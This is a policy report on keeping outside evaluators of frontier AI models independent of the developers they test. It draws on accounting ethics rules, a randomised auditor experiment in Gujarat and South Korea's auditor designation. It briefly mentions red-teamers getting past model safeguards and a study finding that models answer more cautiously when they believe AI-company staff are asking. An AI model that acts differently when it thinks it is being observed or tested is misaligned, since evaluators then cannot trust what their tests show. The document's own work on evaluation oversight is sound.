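# Keeping AI evaluators independent of the developers they test

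## How a developer can sway the people who test its models

A frontier model evaluation tests whether one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time can do dangerous things, and how it behaves when it has the chance. The model's developer runs many of these tests itself. Outside organisations, known as evaluators, run others, because governments, customers and the public have little reason to take a company's word for the safety of its own product. But evaluators mostly work at the developer's invitation, with access the developer grants and sometimes for money it pays. Financial auditors and ship surveyors have long worked under similar arrangements, and regulators in those industries have tried various rules to keep them honest.

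### What evaluators do and who they are

In a typical evaluation, the tester sends prompts to the model through an interface and receives its answers. In a capability evaluation, the tester sets tasks that reveal one ability, such as finding flaws in software, and scores the results. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives a user when that would help it finish a job. Red-teamers try to get past the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The developer often summarises the findings in a system card, the document that companies publish with a new model.

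Some evaluators don't test the model themselves. They judge whether the developer's own evidence supports its conclusions, as the non-profit METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood who posts on the forum LessWrong, calls this "evidence analysis", distinguishes it from "fact generation", and doubts that one organisation should do both. An evaluator that generates facts depends on the developer for access to the model, while one that analyses evidence depends on the developer for many of the facts as well.

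Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Others are non-profits, such as METR and Transluce, or companies, such as the security firms that developers hire to attempt break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models.

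Developers know their systems better than any outsider, so their own tests will always matter. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, accepted this in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) but judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, partly because a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be. However, there is no settled standard for what outside evaluators should check. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" only for a deep check of a company's claims and practices against relevant standards, and wrote that frontier AI auditing in that sense did not yet exist. Several of them work for evaluators, which would gain from more auditing, but the observation is hard to dispute. Without a standard, the developer and the evaluator negotiate what a test covers, and the developer has most of the bargaining power.

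### Where the developer has influence

A developer can influence evaluators by choosing who tests its models. Outside testing is largely voluntary, so a developer that dislikes one evaluator's methods can ask another next time, a practice auditors call opinion shopping. Even if a developer rarely switches, an evaluator that could lose the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Outsiders would struggle to notice a switch because system cards sometimes mention evaluators without naming them.

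Testers face more pressure when the developer pays them. Government institutes run on public money and some non-profits run on donations, so they don't need the developer's fee, but they still need access to its models. The size of a fee also matters, because a small one pays for few hours of skilled work. The crudest form of influence would be a contingent fee, which depends on what the tester finds.

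A developer can also influence which risks the evaluator examines, in which version of the model, and for how long. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence both the scope and the timing of assessments that use non-public information. A developer could ask for tests of biological knowledge and leave out deception, or hand over an unfinished version a week before launch. The resulting report might be accurate even though the risk that mattered went untested. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to define their own measures and criteria, and they note that assessments so far have concentrated on models and paid little attention to how developers manage risk.

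Most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. A few get more, such as an early version of the model, its written reasoning or internal documents, usually under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Deeper access improves the test but makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer, because the developer can withdraw it. Some evaluators are less dependent than others. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Buck wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

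A developer can also share many documents and still not give an evaluator the access it needs. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, regards a million documents as no more useful to an auditor than none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said. A developer may also influence a test by controlling what the model learns about its tester. Researchers at Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models adapt to the person they believe they are talking to and answer employees of AI companies more cautiously, though the effects were small on average.

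The developer may ask to read the evaluator's draft report. The evaluator has good reasons to agree, since the developer can correct errors and spot details that would help an attacker. But the review also gives the developer a chance to argue a finding down from "serious" to "moderate", and the developer knows far more about the model than the evaluator does.

A developer can also sway evaluators more directly, by controlling what they may publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish what they find. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political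 and commercial question, not a technical one". Edwards has a point, because "proprietary" can be read broadly and Anthropic would decide how to read it.

Finally, the developer can offer evaluators further paid work, such as testing its next model or advising on how to fix the weaknesses they found, or it can offer their team leader a job. The prospect of this work can influence evaluators even if nobody mentions it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

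None of this proves that a developer has distorted a published result. Brundage and colleagues write of "potential conflicts of interest", and their evidence concerns access, contracts and reporting habits. Secrecy limits what anyone can infer from the lack of a scandal, because a confidential contract would hide whether an evaluator gave in to a developer or refused to.

### The accountants' method for judging independence

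Accountants have the most developed method for judging pressures of this kind. The *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), requires accountants to look for threats to independence, evaluate how serious each one is, and deal with any that exceed an acceptable level.

A tester's independence has two parts. Independence of mind is the ability to express a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the tester's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. Most practical rules address appearance, because nobody can observe a tester's state of mind.

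IESBA sorts the threats into five categories:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest will improperly influence the tester's judgement or behaviour. An evaluator afraid of losing its biggest customer faces this threat.
- Self-review: the tester will fail to judge properly some earlier work of its own, or of a colleague, on which the present conclusion relies. This happens when an evaluator tests a filter that it helped to build.
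- Advocacy: the tester will promote the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. Lobbying for a law on the client's behalf is one of the code's examples.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship will make the tester too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. Chiodo fears this for evaluators who get a desk and a badge at the developer and join the staff for Friday drinks, and Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".
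- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure will deter the tester from acting objectively. The examples include a threat of dismissal over a disagreement and, closer to AI, a tester who feels pressed to agree because the client has more expertise.

One circumstance can create several threats. According to IESBA, a fee that the client negotiates and pays always creates a self-interest threat and may also create an intimidation threat. IESBA still permits the practice, reasoning that the people who use financial statements generally accept it. The method therefore manages the central conflict of interest in auditing without removing it.

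To decide whether a threat is acceptable, the accountant asks whether a reasonable and informed third party, weighing all the relevant facts, would probably reach the same conclusion. If not, the accountant can remove the cause, for example by selling shares in the client or taking someone off the team. The accountant can also apply a safeguard to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, such as having someone outside the team review the work or a second firm repeat part of it. The third option is to decline or end the work, which is the only option when the accountant cannot remove the cause and no safeguard is strong enough.

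IESBA also sets thresholds for how much a firm that audits financial statements can depend on fees from a single client. The stricter rule covers public interest entities, chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers. If one such client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant, before it issues the second year's opinion, would reduce the threat to its independence enough. If so, it must arrange the review. After five such years in a row, the firm must stop being the auditor unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying serves the public interest. A lack of viable alternative firms can count as a reason. Few evaluators can test frontier models, so if a similar rule applied to them, this exception could easily become the norm. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five consecutive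 years, and crossing it leads to an outside review but doesn't require the firm to leave.

Testing an AI model looks less like auditing accounts than like the other checks accountants carry out, such as those on greenhouse gas figures or a company's internal controls. For these checks, IESBA sets no percentage threshold for fees from one client, so the firm has to judge whether they make up a "large proportion" of its income. The suggested remedies include finding more clients and selling that client fewer other services. The ban on contingent fees still applies in full.

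### The method applied to an invented evaluator

Suppose an evaluator called Larkfield earns 40% of its income from one developer. Larkfield helped design that developer's safeguards and employs several of the developer's former staff. Its contract forbids it to publish without the developer's permission. The developer now asks Larkfield to test the safeguards on a new model.

Earning 40% of its income from the developer creates self-interest and intimidation threats for Larkfield. If it were auditing a listed company's accounts, 40% would be far over the 15% limit. It would need an outside review from the second year and would have to leave after the fifth. The looser rules for other checks set no fixed limit, but few reasonable outsiders would call 40% a small share. An outside reviewer can reduce the threats for a while, but removing them requires many new customers or much lower fees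 from the developer. If Larkfield earns 100 in total and 40 comes from the developer, its other income must grow from 60 to about 227, almost fourfold, before that 40 falls to 15% of the total. Alternatively, it could cut the developer's fees from 40 to below 11. A small evaluator might not survive either change.

Larkfield's design work creates a self-review threat, and Larkfield cannot remove the cause because it has already given the advice. For auditors of public interest entities, IESBA holds that no safeguard can adequately address a self-review threat, and it bans any service that might create one. Its rules for other checks are less strict. They describe a case almost identical to Larkfield's as an example of the threat, in which a firm designs a client's IT controls and then reports on them, but they allow the work if separate staff or an independent reviewer can reduce the threat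 enough. Separate staff would help Larkfield very little, because a finding that the model's safeguards fail would also show that Larkfield gave poor advice, which would harm the whole organisation. Larkfield should refuse to test the model's safeguards. It could still measure what the model can do in chemistry with them switched off, because that would not test Larkfield's own design.

Former employees are an easier problem to solve. Anyone who had significant influence over the model during the period the report covers may not join the team. For someone who left earlier, the decision depends on the post they held, how long ago they left and what they would do on the team, and having a colleague review their work may be enough. IESBA's rule on shares is simpler and bars team members and their immediate families from holding a direct financial interest in the client, so a tester who still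 owns stock in the developer must sell it or stay off the team.

The remaining issue is the developer's veto over publication. IESBA does not list a veto among its examples of intimidation, and accountants owe their clients a duty of confidentiality, which IESBA defends on the ground that clients speak more freely when they trust that it will be kept. So Larkfield has to apply the general method. A veto fits the definition of an intimidation threat well, because it lets the developer punish an unwelcome conclusion by suppressing it. No safeguard inside Larkfield can prevent this. A second reviewer may improve the report, but the developer can still stop anyone from reading it. Larkfield therefore has to remove the veto before starting work, by negotiating a right to publish with narrow exceptions for matters such as security. If the developer refuses, Larkfield should not present the work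 as an independent evaluation, though it could still do the job as private advice and call it that.

Safeguards can reduce the threats from the former staff and, for a time, the threat from the fees. The self-review threat calls for Larkfield to refuse the work, as does the veto if the developer will not give it up. IESBA also asks the tester to weigh the combined effect of several threats, and here they look worse together than any one of them alone. The only threat Larkfield does not face is advocacy, which would arise if its director vouched for the model at the launch event.

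### Who judges the judge

The main weakness of the method is that Larkfield applies it to itself. The firm has to imagine what a reasonable third party would conclude, and it judges whether 40% of its income is too much to have at stake. The code warns that conscious or unconscious bias affects how people identify and evaluate threats, but the remedies it offers, such as training and consultation, also depend on the person who has the bias.

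Defenders of the method can reply that outsiders check the answers. Firms must record the threats they treated with safeguards or found hard to judge, along with their reasons, so an inspector can later read the file and disagree. IESBA counts professional monitoring and disciplinary procedures among the conditions that affect how serious a threat is. The reply is good where an inspector exists and can impose a penalty. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. Without such a body, an evaluator that adopts the accountants' method is the only judge of its own independence. Inspection also comes after the evaluation, when the developer may already have relied on a bad report to release the model.

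### Why disclosure is a weak remedy

An easier option would be to disclose the conflict and let readers discount the report accordingly. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, among other protections. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy included disclosure, though the policies otherwise differed.

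*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed experimentally that disclosing a conflict of interest can fail to protect people from biased advice. People generally discount such advice too little, even when they know of the adviser's conflict. Advisers may also slant their advice further after disclosing, because they feel that having given fair warning morally licenses them to exaggerate and because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

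A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the true value of something is 100 and an adviser with a hidden conflict of interest puts it at 110. Once the conflict is public, the adviser says 125, and the listener subtracts 10 to allow for the conflict. The listener ends up at 115, further from the truth than if they had fully believed the original advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, later studied strategic exaggeration and moral licensing as separate mechanisms by which disclosure can lead to more biased advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments disagree, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. They distrust the favourable results because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear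 that the adviser is lying on purpose. That objection applies with some force to AI testing, where a conflicted evaluator is more likely to make many small judgement calls in the developer's favour than to lie.

Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and stood to gain if the client overrated one jar. They concluded that mandatory disclosure of such conflicts of interest can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In the experiment, the client is the person who needs the truth, but an AI evaluator's client is usually the developer, so evaluators who compete for clients may end up competing to be lenient.

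An evaluation also differs from advice about coins because other people can sometimes repeat the test, which limits how far an evaluator can exaggerate. Disclosure is worth requiring because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on fees that nobody reports, a benefit that none of these experiments measured. But it is a poor substitute for rules that change the relationship between evaluators and developers.

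### Rules that change the relationship

Regulators, courts and contracting parties have several such rules to choose from:

- Assignment: a regulator, a neutral body or chance selects the tester, and the tested firm does not.
- Rotation: the auditing firm, or the person who leads the audit, must change after a fixed period.
- Joint audit: two separate firms carry out one audit and both answer for the conclusion.
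- Ban on advisory work: a tester may not sell consulting or other services to a firm that it also tests.
- Ban on contingent fees: a tester's pay may not depend on what it finds.
- Cooling-off period: a tester must wait for a minimum time before returning to a client, or a person must wait before moving between tester and client.
- Accreditation: an authoritative body formally recognises a tester as competent and impartial, usually with repeated checks.
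- Back-check: someone else takes a second measurement to see whether the first tester reported truthfully.
- Liability: a tester that certifies carelessly must compensate people whom the careless work harmed.
- Publication right: a tester may publish its findings without the tested firm's consent, usually with stated exceptions.

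## Randomly assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists tested two of these rules, assignment and back-checks, in a randomised experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Over two years, they worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to change who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution.

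### How the old system failed

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court, dissatisfied with official inspections, required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

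The scheme already had several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification with the board every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the board could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But the board's review of the reports was mostly a formality, and the plants, the auditors and the board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

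Prices help explain why. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price an auditor could not afford to take all the samples and presumably invented some readings.

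### The experiment

The sample consisted of 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one as a control group.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor did. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen but not where or when.

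In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. For each pollutant they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check, scaled it by how much back-check readings normally varied, and averaged the results into one score per auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor earned the same whether the plant passed or failed, so this was not the kind of contingent fee that accountants ban.

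Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some control plants without warning the plants' auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed emissions at plants in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting came from readings of suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while back-checks found 59%.

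The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. Bunching alone would not have proved fraud, since plants might clean up just enough to comply, or a friendly regulator might set the limit where most plants already are. In either case, though, the back-checks would have bunched there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document a very low reading. Some of the false numbers may therefore have come from auditors who skipped the work, rather than from auditors hiding pollution they had measured.

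Other pollutants followed the same pattern. Across all of them, about 56% of back-check readings in the control group met the legal standard, but auditors reported a compliance rate 29 percentage points higher.

### Effects on auditors and plants

The new system cut that 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but it did not end false reporting. For particulate matter, auditors in the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

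Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself to check whether the results might only reflect more honest firms volunteering for the new system. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old. The researchers also compared these firms' reports with back-checks, using a much smaller sample, and found an effect in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance. On balance, the evidence suggests that the auditors' behaviour depended more on the terms they worked under than on which firms they were.

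Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average also depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

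The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from plants far above it. The board's penalties explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest report.

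### Which part did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central pool and the back-checks together, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve alone. The sample was too small to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, for reasons that are sensible but that the experiment did not test. Without random assignment, plants would still look for lenient auditors even if a central pool paid the fee, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings, or accept side payments from the plant. And random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

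The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system drifted down over 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues infer that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but they note that this evidence is not experimental. Other changes at about the same time might have contributed to the jump. The researchers showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings and reallocated plants, and the number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27. The bonus cannot explain the whole improvement, because auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the first season.

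Back-checks may also improve accuracy on their own. After surprise back-checks in the control group, auditors who had recently had a plant checked became more accurate at other control plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

*The plumbing of third party audits (2017)*, a blog post, objects that a weak public agency struggles to manage one layer of audits, and that the experiment added a second, supervised by committed research staff. The post argues that a test of single audits without back-checks would have been more useful to officials. The objection is fair on cost and effort, but the old system was already a single layer of audits. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also concede that the results might weaken over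 time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Whether the reform lasted and spread

The board adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the board's revised scheme of January 2015 included random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that since March 2015 software has assigned auditors to plants across the state, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits which plant, and that plants pay a fixed fee. In J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Duflo welcomed the adoption of "key components" of the system. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL lists the accuracy bonus as part of the 2015 scheme.

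Random assignment has lasted for at least several years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020), a notice from a compliance company, records that the board would again assign auditors at random for 2020–21. It is harder to tell whether the auditors have stayed honest. 3ie and J-PAL both have a stake in the reform's success, and neither gives a new measurement of the reports' accuracy since 2015.

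Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the design. Under an order from the pollution board in the state of Odisha (OSPCB, 2017), the board is to draw auditors at random from its own panel and pay them itself, while plants pay the board a set fee. Plants that submit these audits are exempt from the board's routine inspections, which removes one way to discover a bad audit.

At the national level, the Environment Audit Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment and forbid auditors to check their own earlier work. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also create an agency to certify auditors and monitor their performance, but don't mention back-checks among its duties. One clause refers to audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems to conflict with random assignment. The scheme has been slow to start. According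 to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, the ministry gave the council the agency's role in March 2026. In a notice on 26 May, the council said that application forms for auditors would be available "soon".

### Assignment and pooled fees for AI evaluators

*Outsider Oversight (2022)*, a paper on AI audits, cites the Gujarat experiment as evidence that evaluators should not take money from the companies they test. It describes the pool that paid the auditors as distributed by the government, but the researchers raised the money for the study, so the experiment did not show that a government or an industry would keep funding such a pool.

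For AI, developers could pay a levy into a pool, and a regulator or clearinghouse could match evaluators with models. The evaluator would no longer rely on the developer for its fee or its next job. Like the government institutes, it would still need access, possibly far more than a pollution auditor, who only has to enter the plant and reach the outlet pipe. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations (2024)* warns that private auditors appointed by a public body may have less privileged access than the body itself, and the extra bureaucracy may cause delays.

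Random assignment also works best when testers are interchangeable. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same list of pollutants by standard methods, but a team that tests an AI model's hacking skills cannot replace one that tests its knowledge of dangerous viruses. Testers would have to be drawn at random within each specialism, sometimes from a very short list. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they must first do a lot of work to learn about a client, and that advice would suit frontier AI.

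### Back-checks for AI evaluations

Suppose an evaluator reports 50 results on a new model and 5 of them are false. A second team picks 10 of the 50 at random, the same 20% rate as in Gujarat, and runs those tests again. The chance that all five false results fall among the 40 that nobody checks is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31

so the second team has about a 69% chance of catching at least one. An evaluator that did this with three models in a row would have only a 3% chance of escaping every time. But if just one result is false, perhaps the one that decides whether the model is safe to release, the chance of catching it is only 20%. It would be better to re-run the most important results every time and choose the rest at random.

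The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false result. If it does so only half the time, the 69% falls to about 42%. To make a re-run reliable, the second team needs:

- The same model version. Developers update and withdraw models, so someone must keep an exact copy of the one tested.
- The same settings. These include the instructions given to the model, the tools it could use, how long it could work and how much randomness its answers contained.
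- The same access. A result from a model with its safeguards removed cannot be checked through the public product.
- The original tasks and scoring rules, including any human judgements about what counted as success.

A model is in one way easier to check than a factory, because a copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. The model's answers still vary, however. If it succeeds at a task 30% of the time, it will average 6 successes in 20 attempts, but 4 in one run and 8 in another would not be unusual. The two teams therefore need many attempts, or a margin agreed in advance, before they call a difference suspicious. Many attempts cost little when a computer scores the answers, but far more when the test is a trial with human volunteers.

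Low effort by evaluators is a harder problem than invented results. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too early. An evaluator who wants to please a developer can therefore make a half-hearted attempt and truthfully report that the model failed. A second team that repeats the same steps will get the same low score and confirm it.

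To catch this kind of leniency, the second team has to design its own test and try harder than the first. If it then finds a dangerous ability that the first team missed, the first team may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky, and a regulator would need expert judgement to decide which. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be risky here, because evaluators who earned more for matching the second team would have little reason to search for abilities that the second team might overlook.

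Pollution readings have a legal limit, so it is clear what counts as a false pass, and the regulator has grounds to punish a plant that exceeds the limit. Many AI evaluation results have no such limit, and a developer may decide for itself which score is too high. More honest evaluators would still give the public better information. But the Gujarat plants that reduced their pollution were the ones that risked losing their electricity, and a developer that faces no penalty for a bad result has less reason to change its model.

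## Auditors chosen by the regulator in South Korea

South Korea assigns auditors on a much larger scale than Gujarat does. A listed company there chooses its own financial auditor for six years, and then the regulator chooses one for the next three. Parliament introduced the rule after an audit firm missed a huge fraud at a shipbuilder. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but it never came into force. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed one for AI.

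### How to detect opinion shopping

Assigning auditors is mainly a remedy for opinion shopping, in which a company chooses or replaces its auditor to get a favourable result. Opinion shopping is hard to detect because companies that dismiss their auditors are often in financial trouble and may get a bad opinion from the new auditor too. Comparing opinions before and after the change might therefore suggest that the company gained nothing by switching, even if the old auditor would have been harsher still.

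In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) predicted the audit opinion that each British company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditor. The method estimates each company's probability of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and if it switches. If companies tend to switch when switching lowers that probability and stay when switching would raise it, they are probably shopping for opinions.

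A company might have a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor and a 45% chance from a new one. Switching would lower the risk, though the company might still get an unfavourable opinion. If the numbers were reversed, the company could shop for an opinion by keeping its present auditor. Lennox found that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to switch.

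A later paper on American companies, *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002), estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, when a company would have a better idea of what opinion its auditor was going to give. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing audit firm, but not by changing the partner in charge.

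The method estimates an opinion that no auditor issued, and a company may have a good reason to expect a better opinion from another auditor. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm. These companies received better opinions, but the researchers concluded that the companies mostly wanted expertise and better information. The 17% is therefore a rough estimate, and it also implies that most dismissals had other motives.

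More competition is unlikely to solve the problem. The Trusted Professional's *More Competition Between Audit Firms Means More Opinion Shopping by Clients* reports that clients shop more for favorable opinions when audit firms compete more. If the same holds for AI, more evaluators would give developers more chances to find a lenient one, unless someone else chose the evaluator.

### How designation works

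South Korea assigned auditors to companies until 1981 and then let companies choose their own, though the regulator could still designate an auditor for companies it had reason to worry about. A scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, which broke in 2015, changed this. The audit firm Anjin had overlooked 5.7 trillion won (about $5 billion) of accounting fraud, according to Asia Economy's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. A new audit law took effect in November 2018, and the regulator made the first periodic designations in 2019, for audits of the 2020 accounts.

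The rule covers large unlisted companies whose owners also manage them, and listed companies except those on a small exchange for young firms. These companies must file basic information with the regulator each September, according to *GAAS* (2024), a bulletin from the Korean accounting firm Samil PwC. If they don't, the regulator may designate an auditor for that reason alone. The law exempts a company if the regulator has examined its accounts within the past six years and found no breach of accounting standards.

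The regulator matches companies to audit firms largely by size, so the biggest companies get the biggest firms, whereas Gujarat draws auditors by lot. After receiving a preliminary notice, a company can ask for a different auditor, for instance because the designated firm has a conflict of interest, but the regulator also chooses any replacement.

Ji reported in *The Number of Auditor-Designated Companies Decreased by 80 This Year* that the regulator sent preliminary notices to 1,498 companies in 2022. Of these, 665 had completed their six years of free choice. The other 833 were discretionary designations, which the regulator makes when a company has a strong incentive to manipulate its earnings or needs a strict audit for another reason. Counting both kinds, more than half of listed companies had a designated auditor.

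### Fees, hours and audit quality

The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million (about $250,000) in 2021, according to a companies' association cited in Asia Economy's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Auditors also spent more hours on each audit. Designation doesn't explain the whole increase, because the same law raised the penalties for auditors who fail, which gave all of them a reason to do more work.

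It is less clear whether audits improved. Nobody has repeated a sample of Korean audits, as Gujarat's back-checkers did with pollution readings, so researchers rely on indirect signs. The most common is discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that depends on accounting judgements and a statistical model cannot explain. Large discretionary accruals suggest managers are manipulating profits.

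Evidence from the older, selective designations was mixed. Bae, Kallapur and Rho's *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* found no sign of higher quality in accruals, audit hours or the share of modified opinions, which express some reservation about the accounts. But *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation*, which covered more than 4,000 company-years from 1994 to 2002, found that share prices responded more strongly to profits when an assigned auditor had checked them. Assignment may have made auditors appear more independent without measurably changing the audits.

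Findings on the periodic system are also mixed. Mun examined 980 observations of companies on Korea's main exchange from 2019 and 2020 and found that designation had no significant effect on accruals. Mun had to infer which companies had been designated because the regulator doesn't publish the list. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* looked at whether companies smoothed their earnings from year to year and associated designation with better reporting.

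Two studies in the same journal issue reached opposite conclusions about the average effect. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) used data on listed companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that quality fell after designation. It rose only at companies that had kept the same auditor for at least six years beforehand. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) found that quality improved, mainly where auditors put in the most effort. But designated auditors did no better on average than freely chosen ones who had served their clients for the same length of time.

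These results suggest that some of the benefit comes from having a new auditor, whoever selects it. Companies made this argument against designation in 2023. However, the second study also found that quality fell once designation ended and companies hired new auditors of their own choice. If a new auditor were enough, quality should not have fallen. Auditors may relax when the client chooses them again, or they may only need time to learn about a new client. The second explanation fits the study's finding that quality was much the same at companies that changed auditor for other reasons.

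The evidence from Korea is therefore weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Designation probably makes auditors work harder, and it seems most useful where a company and its auditor have worked together for a long time, but it has not clearly improved the average audit.

### Complaints and changes to the rules

The regulator surveyed 156 newly designated companies in 2022. They complained of high fees, overly intensive audits, unreasonable demands for documents and disputes between their old and new auditors, and said quality had barely improved. But companies have reason to dislike a stricter auditor. According to Asia Economy's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies*, the regulator heard a more favourable view from foreign investment banks, Korean pension funds and credit rating agencies, which use the accounts but don't pay for the audits.

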